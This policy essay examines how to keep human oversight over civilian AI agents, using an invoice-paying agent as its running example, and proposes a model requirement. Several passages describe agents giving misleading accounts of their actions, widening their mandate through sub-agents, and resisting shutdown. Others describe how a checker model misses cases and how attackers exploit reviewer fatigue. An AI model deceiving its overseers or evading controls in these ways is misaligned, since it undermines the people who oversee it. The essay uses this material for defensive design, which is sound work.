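Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is an older rule that already binds companies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

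An ordinary payment to a company does not raise this issue. But suppose the agent judges a freelance designer's invoice to be fraudulent, withholds a month's income and removes her from the list of suppliers. She could plausibly argue that the decision affects her significantly and ask for a person to review it. That review would happen after the decision and at her request, whereas Article 14 provides for people who can oversee a system while it runs.

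A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm". Guidelines that the European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision, if the software has in effect already determined it.

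### Guidance written for agents

The European texts mostly describe systems that produce an output for somebody to consider. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) for systems that act. It advises organisations to assess and limit the risks before deployment, for example by restricting an agent's tools and access to data. It also advises them to make named people accountable, add technical controls, and inform and train users.

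For the invoice agent, the framework's most useful advice is to choose which actions a person must approve. It suggests those that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. The clerk would then approve payments to new accounts and unusually large sums, but not every email. Because people get tired of alerts and trust systems that have worked well, the framework also recommends checking whether the oversight still works. It is voluntary, though an organisation remains legally responsible for what its agents do.

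American work has been mainly technical. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how to identify agents and control what they may access. If an agent makes payments using a clerk's password, the bank's records show them as hers. If the agent has its own identity, the bank can give it a lower limit, log its payments separately and cut it off without locking her out. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but a customer or insurer can make them binding by writing them into a contract.

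### How often people approve what agents ask

The best figures on practice come from developers of coding agents that ask permission before changing files or running commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But someone who approves so many requests has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledged that users stop paying close attention.

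Many users of AI agents stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users approved all the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

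Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but part of the increase has a less flattering explanation. Users have to interrupt an agent that approves its own actions if they want to object, whereas they can object without interrupting when the agent stops for approval. The interruption rate also does not show how many mistakes users missed. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident, or had safer tasks, from the beginning.

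The company concluded that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It benefits from this conclusion because it sells agents, but its figures support the narrower point that frequent prompts wear people out. Permissions can replace some of these prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining its agent to approved folders and network connections had reduced prompts by 84% in internal use.

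Another replacement is a second AI model that checks each action. In Anthropic's tests for auto mode, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The checker may still do better than a tired person, but Anthropic did not test people on the same cases.

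These figures describe programmers in early 2026, and the models and habits may have changed since. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of a file. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. The invoice agent's job is to take an action that is hard to reverse, so a clerk who copied the programmers' habits would take a larger risk.

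### Green's objection to oversight policies

Doubts about human approval are older than today's agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from various countries on software that helps officials make decisions, for instance about benefits or bail. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green found that the evidence did not support the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, because people mostly could not judge the quality of an algorithm's advice or reliably correct its mistakes.

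He also argued that the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, since the agency can point to the official who makes the final decision, and that they shift blame to that official when something goes wrong. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

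The review predates the final AI Act and the spread of agents, and some later evidence, such as the experiment with West Point cadets, is less bleak. The Act also addresses part of the criticism by naming automation bias and requiring overseers to have training and authority.

The EU AI Act goes only part of the way towards Green's proposal. Under Article 27, which has been postponed together with Articles 14 and 26, public bodies and some private deployers will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They will have to describe the human oversight measures in the assessment and submit it to the authorities. They will not have to include evidence that the people assigned to oversight can catch the system's mistakes, or get the public's approval.

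## Which elements carry over to civilian AI agents and which fail

Developers of AI agents have already borrowed from the weapons debate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the human "in the loop" to aviation, machine learning and autonomous weapons, and credits the weapons debate with the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions. Approving actions one at a time has a poor record in war, as the Patriot accidents showed. Limits like those a commander sets before launch may be more useful to a company, because they still work when nobody is watching.

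The bicycle company's invoice agent is a fair test of which elements carry over, because its task is narrow, its payments are hard to reverse, and the clerk cannot watch everything it does. The judgments below about each element are inferences from the weapons texts and from research on agents, not settled law or established findings.

### The argument over borrowing

One argument against applying the weapons standards to civilian agents is that the reason for those standards doesn't carry over. Article 36 based its standard on the premise that people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without human control. Hardly anyone feels that way about a standing order that pays the rent. Without this premise, human control over an agent is useful only for preventing mistakes, and requiring a clerk's approval may make things worse if the software makes fewer mistakes than she does. Oversight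 also costs money and, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work autonomously.

Unlike most weapons, agents also often choose how to pursue a goal. A loitering munition may hit the wrong truck, but it cannot decide to delay the convoy by writing to its fuel supplier instead. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) identifies six control failures that come with abilities such as interpreting goals, planning and using tools, and argues that existing safety frameworks do not address them.

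*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that agents based on language models are incompatible with context-appropriate human judgment and control in lethal settings, because people let the agents both take the initiative and interpret the situation. It seems odd to rely on this weapons standard for agents in an office if such agents cannot meet it in war.

Heyns, by contrast, argued in 2017 that meaningful human control should guide AI in general, a view that *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites and shares. A principle this broad would not help the bicycle company much. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed case, using the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence.

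The agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If the leader approved each reply, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, but if she only read summaries afterwards, she would notice some problems too late. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason such as a full calendar. Most of the refusals go to her students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

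Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It would set out the work's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what the agent should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda. They present this as a way to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because the agent would respond to her long-term commitments as well as to the reasons for each reply.

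A commander does something similar when he sets the area, hours and target type for a munition. But he may get only one chance per munition, whereas the group leader in the office can correct her instructions every week. Baum and colleagues do not expect her to foresee everything, and they rely on these corrections to cover what she missed.

How predictable an agent's effects are depends largely on its task. A company can set limits that make the effects of an invoice agent fairly predictable. It could not do the same for an agent told to "cut our costs", which might cancel an insurance policy or pay every supplier late. Civilian agents are not used to kill, which removes one reason to want a person behind every decision, but the practical reasons for limits, tests and a way to stop the agent remain. Whether an element is worth borrowing therefore depends on its original purpose.

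| Element of the weapons standards | Purpose in weapons policy | Counterpart for the invoice agent | Does the purpose survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes | The commander can foresee the effects | Limits on payees, tools, amounts, running time and number of payments | Yes |
| No change of mission parameters by the weapon | The commander's decision stays valid | The agent cannot add payees or raise its own limits | Yes |
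| New review after a significant change | The approval matches the weapon in use | New tests after a change of model, tools or task | Yes |
| Realistic testing | Users learn how the weapon fails | Trials with messy and fraudulent invoices | Yes, but less for open-ended tasks |
| Timely deactivation | Someone can prevent a strike that has become wrong | Withdrawing bank access and cancelling pending payments | Yes, if payments wait before they go out |
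| Trained operators with a usable interface | People can judge and intervene | A clerk with the documents, time and authority to refuse | Yes |
| A responsible person | Someone answers for the result | A manager who controls the limits | Yes |
| Compliance with IHL | People know what they must judge | Many different laws and the company's own aims | No |
| Military chain of command | Orders and discipline connect the people involved | Contracts between separate companies | No |
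| Senior review of each type of weapon | Officials stop weapons that are not ready | Senior review of each deployment | No, except for a few high-risk uses |
| "Appropriate" judgment, as the user's organisation sees it | The standard can fit different weapons | The company assesses its own oversight | No |
| Effects that people can anticipate | Armies avoid indiscriminate attacks | Predicting what the agent will do | Only for narrow tasks |
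| A focus on each strike | People prevent a single irreversible harm | Approval of individual payments | Only in part |

### Limits the agent cannot change

Commanders limit a weapon's area, targets and time partly to reduce the risk to civilians and partly, as Just Security points out, to keep the weapon in conditions where it performs well. Both reasons apply to the invoice agent. If its developers tested it on German and English invoices, the company can avoid giving it Portuguese ones.

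A time limit matters even when the agent's daily spending is capped. The agent can pay at most €20,000 a day, but if the company compares its books with its bank statements only once a month, a fault could cost €420,000 over 21 working days before anyone noticed. If the agent's bank access expired every Friday until a manager reviewed the week's payments and renewed it, the most it could lose would be €100,000. Similarly, a tight boundary on the search drone did much less good without a tight time limit.

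The Geneva experts dropped the limit on the number of engagements. A civilian rule should keep it, because a bank can count payments easily and reliably. Suppose a dishonest supplier on the approved list splits a false bill for €18,000 into nine invoices of €2,000, each within the agent's limit. A maximum of two payments per supplier per day would hold back seven of them until someone reviewed them.

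Limits on geographical area have no close equivalent for civilian AI agents. An agent that can send email can reach almost anyone, so the company has to limit the agent's tools and the accounts it can use, rather than where it operates.

The rule that a weapon may not change its own mission without a human also carries over, but for an agent it needs to specify which human, because a fraudster could email new instructions. Only a named manager should be able to change the agent's limits, through a system the agent cannot use.

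The agent still needs some freedom within its limits. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the Geneva experts that the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". For an office agent, the equivalent of navigation would be choosing the order of payments or retrying a failed transfer. A munition may reasonably dodge a missile, but self-protection is a poor model for an office agent, which should never protect itself from a clerk trying to switch it off.

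An agent could also widen its mandate while its formal limits stayed the same. It might hand work to a second agent with access to more accounts, so any agent it starts should have no more permissions than it has. It might also note during one job that a certain supplier's deliveries are always complete, and stop checking them in later jobs. Restrictions at the bank would not catch the skipped checks, so the company would have to delete such notes regularly or let the clerk read and correct them.

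### Testing, and testing again after a change

The ICRC considers testing and adequate predictability essential to meaningful human control, and the clerk who checks the agent's payments depends on them too. To decide which payments to check, she needs to know whether the agent confuses an invoice with a reminder for it.

Testing should be easier for a company's invoice-paying agent than for an autonomous weapon. The company can run last year's invoices through the agent with a dummy bank account and compare the results with what its staff paid. It can add blurred scans, duplicate bills and documents with hidden instructions. Fraudsters adapt, as enemies do, so the company should also have someone try to trick the agent.

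If the agent makes no wrong payments in 1,000 trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At 300 payments a day, that would be almost one wrong payment a day.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about testing. They argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough tests of long tasks cost more than most companies could afford. This argument is strong for general-purpose agents but weaker for an agent that reads an invoice, makes a few comparisons and then pays or asks a question, because a company can test most of the combinations that matter.

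An approval offers little assurance once the system has changed. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for a new review when a modification significantly affected how a weapon selects targets or its expected effects. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent would need a new review when it is given a new underlying model, a new tool or a new kind of invoice.

The company should compare the new version with the one it originally approved, as the American directive does for weapons. Suppose the approved agent pays 0.10% of invoices twice, and each monthly update adds 0.02 percentage points. No single update looks alarming, but after a year the rate is 0.34%, more than three times the approved rate.

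A buyer may not know that the model has changed if the seller runs it on its own servers. The seller therefore has to announce changes in advance or let customers keep the old version until they have tested the new one. Armies can demand this in a contract, but a small bicycle company probably can't, so a law would have to require it.

### A stop that comes in time

In the Geneva draft, a timer could replace a person's ability to call off the weapon. A civilian equivalent is to have an AI agent's bank access expire every Friday. If a clerk sees on Tuesday that the agent is paying a fraudster, the expiry limits the damage but does not let the clerk stop the payments before Friday.

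*Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, especially when their actions are irreversible. Instant transfers are one such action, but the company can add a delay, giving itself time that a commander often does not have. Most invoices are due weeks after they arrive, so the bank could hold each payment for a day before sending it. During that day, the clerk could stop the agent and cancel all queued payments at almost no cost.

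A delay would be less acceptable for an agent that buys electricity minute by minute. With such an agent, the company would have to rely on tighter limits, as a ship's crew relies on the Phalanx gun having a predictable target. It also has to make sure the off switch stops any other agents its agent has started.

### The clerk and the manager

The GGE on LAWS draft asks states to provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, partly to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. All of this applies to the clerk. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person using an agent to get work done is often also the person who must catch its mistakes. If the clerk's manager judges her by how many invoices she clears, she has a reason to check them less carefully. Someone else could set her targets, or a colleague who did not order the goods could check unusual payments.

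The clerk's skills may also fade. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation, known as the irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less practice people have at the work they must take over when it fails. They recommend training people to notice their own fatigue, rotating overseers and preserving skills. To stay in practice, the clerk could, for example, process twenty invoices a week herself.

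The clerk should not have to rely on the agent's description of a payment, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind also expects attacks that deceive human reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. In such an attack, the clerk would base her approval on text written by a fraudster.

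An AI agent, like a munition, cannot be held answerable, so somebody also has to answer for it. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who delegates work to an agent must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She has to explain what happened, why she chose the agent's limits and what she will change, but she does not necessarily have to pay for every loss.

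The company should not name the clerk as the person responsible. She did not choose the agent or set its limits, so naming her would mainly protect the people who did. A finance manager who can lower the limits or switch the agent off is a better choice.

### How many actions a person can approve

Suppose a larger company's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, including payments, messages to suppliers and corrections to orders. A clerk who spent 20 seconds approving each action would need 11.1 hours, more than a working day, and 20 seconds is still too short to compare an invoice with an order. Checking each action for three minutes would take 100 hours, a day's work for about thirteen people.

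The company could instead ask her to review only payments that exceed a set amount or go to a new payee. If these make up 3% of the actions, she has 60 cases a day, which take three hours at three minutes each. She has nine times as long for each case and can call a supplier when something looks wrong.

She does not see the other 1,940 actions. If 0.5% of them are wrong and each mistake costs €80 on average, the company loses about €776 a day, or €194,000 in a year of 250 working days. A dishonest supplier who learns the set amount can stay just below it. If the system recognises payees by name, it may not treat a known supplier's new bank account as a new payee, so the rule should refer to account numbers.

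Some harms have no amount of money attached. The agent might reveal one supplier's prices in a message to another. It might also send questions to small workshops more often than to large suppliers because the workshops' invoices are less tidy. Each question would be reasonable, but the workshops would regularly get paid late, much as the students in Baum and colleagues' example lost their meetings.

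A random sample would catch some of this. Checking 40 of the remaining 1,940 actions, at three minutes each, would take the clerk another 2 hours. If 0.5% of the actions were wrong, she would have about an 18% chance of drawing at least one mistake on any given day and about an 87% chance over ten working days, assuming she recognises every mistake she draws. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a recurring fault, but it would probably miss one clever fraud, which would have only a 2% chance of being in that day's sample. To find the late payments to workshops, somebody would have to compare groups of suppliers over several weeks.

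Checking more cases can reduce safety. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases and then becomes less reliable with each further one. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult. For a reviewer who could handle 25 cases well, the best policy sent her 64% of the actions and still let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when she had to review everything.

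This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and the study had no human participants. The high failure rates are also partly due to the difficult examples. But the assumption is plausible, and it suggests that 60 cases a day may be too many for one clerk. By Turan's formula, a clerk who can handle 25 cases well would be about 30% reliable by the sixtieth, while two clerks with 30 cases each would still be about 90% reliable at the end. The formula ignores the breaks that real clerks take, so the company should test its own staff with planted errors before relying on either figure.

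An attacker can also exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try this on the bicycle company by sending dozens of slightly odd but genuine-looking invoices on the last day of the month, followed by the fraudulent one. A sudden rise in unusual cases should therefore pause the agent rather than make the clerk work faster.

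Companies that sell agents have reached a similar view about approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that, in comments to the American standards institute NIST, Microsoft argued for sending people only the uncertain or higher-impact actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

Five agents like this one would produce 300 unusual cases a day, which would take 15 hours to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails. A limit on cases per reviewer would expose it, because the agents would have to wait once the clerk reached her limit.

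### Where the military model breaks down

International humanitarian law (IHL) sets out what a commander must judge, but no single body of law does this for the clerk. Tax law, data protection law and contracts may all apply to the same invoice, and many bad payments, such as paying a bill six weeks early, break no law. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes a related gap for cyber weapons. The AI Act provides for oversight and an enforcement body but excludes state actors, while IHL protects civilians in war. Neither fully defines the purpose of overseeing an agent. The company therefore has to write down which outcomes the agent must avoid, including harm to people outside the company, before anyone can judge whether the oversight works.

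A chain of command is no easier to copy. An officer can give orders to everyone involved in a strike, and soldiers who disobey may face military courts. The people who shape a payment work for the bicycle company, the seller of the agent, the developer of the model and the bank, and the finance manager can command only her own staff. If a supplier also uses an agent, the two agents might agree on a new payment schedule at night with no one in charge of both.

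Contracts and laws have to connect these companies instead, and some duties must fall on developers, because a clerk cannot repair an agent that follows instructions hidden in a document. The Geneva text is little help here, since Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer mentioned design and development.

Senior review fails because there would be too many agents to review. In the American system, three officials can examine each new weapon because there are few new weapons. If a million companies each deployed an agent and each review took one hour, the work would occupy nearly 600 people for a year. An outside body could cover many deployments at once by examining each agent as a product, but it would not know whether a particular company had set the limit at €2,000 or €2 million, so each company would still need to check its own settings. Officials could reserve individual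 reviews for uses that could seriously harm many people, such as an agent that controls part of a power grid.

The word "appropriate" would cause even more problems for civilian AI agents than it does at the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot easily check the Department of Defense's judgment, but Congress at least receives reports. A company saves money by reducing oversight, while its mistakes may harm other people, such as an unpaid designer or a rejected applicant.

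People also disagree about risk in good faith. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. The gap between these simulated reviewers gives some idea of how widely "appropriate" could be interpreted. The company knows its business, so it should choose its own limits, as long as it records them and an auditor can compare them with what happened.

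The requirement to anticipate effects is harder to replace. Nobody can predict an agent's actions well on an open-ended task, but a company can sometimes limit the worst result instead. For example, it could let a cost-cutting agent read contracts and draft proposals but not cancel anything. If the agent can also send messages in the company's name, even the worst result becomes hard to estimate. The logic of the weapons rules would then imply that the company should not use the agent with those powers. This is an inference, and many companies would resist it because agents that can act are worth more to them than agents that can only suggest.

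Finally, the weapons debate concentrates on the moment of a strike because one strike can kill and nobody can undo it. The invoice agent can also make a single terrible payment, and individual approval is useful for catching one. But much of the harm it could do would come from small losses, late payments and careless messages, so somebody has to review a month of its behaviour as well as single payments.

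### A model requirement

The wording below is a proposal built from the elements that carry over to civilian AI agents. No existing law contains it in this form. It would apply to any organisation that lets an AI agent take actions affecting people or money outside a test environment.

1. The organisation names a person who answers for the agent and has the authority to change its limits and switch it off.
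2. Before use, that person records the agent's purpose, the harms it must avoid, and limits on its tools, the parties it deals with, amounts, number of actions and running time. Systems outside the agent enforce these limits wherever possible.
3. The agent cannot widen its limits, renew its own permission or give another agent more access than it has.
4. The organisation tests the agent in realistic conditions, including attempts to deceive it, and repeats the tests when a change could make it behave materially differently from the version it approved. Suppliers announce such changes in advance.
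5. A trained person reviews actions that are unusual, high-impact or hard to reverse. She has independent information, enough time and the authority to refuse, and the organisation limits her caseload and measures how many planted errors she catches.
6. The organisation checks a random sample of the other actions and regularly looks for harm that has built up over many of them.
7. A person can stop the agent and its pending actions before they take effect. Where the task allows, irreversible actions wait long enough to make this possible.
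8. The organisation keeps records that let an auditor reconstruct what the agent did, which limits applied and who approved what.

For the bicycle company, most of this would fit on a page. The finance manager would write down the approved accounts, the €2,000 and €20,000 limits, the Friday expiry and the one-day delay, and the clerk would spend part of each day on unusual payments and the sample. A freelancer whose agent only sorts her own receipts would not need a caseload limit or an auditor, so a legislator would have to exempt small and easily reversible uses. An agent told to "cut our costs" and given full access to the company's email and bank accounts would fail the second item, because nobody could write down meaningful limits for it.
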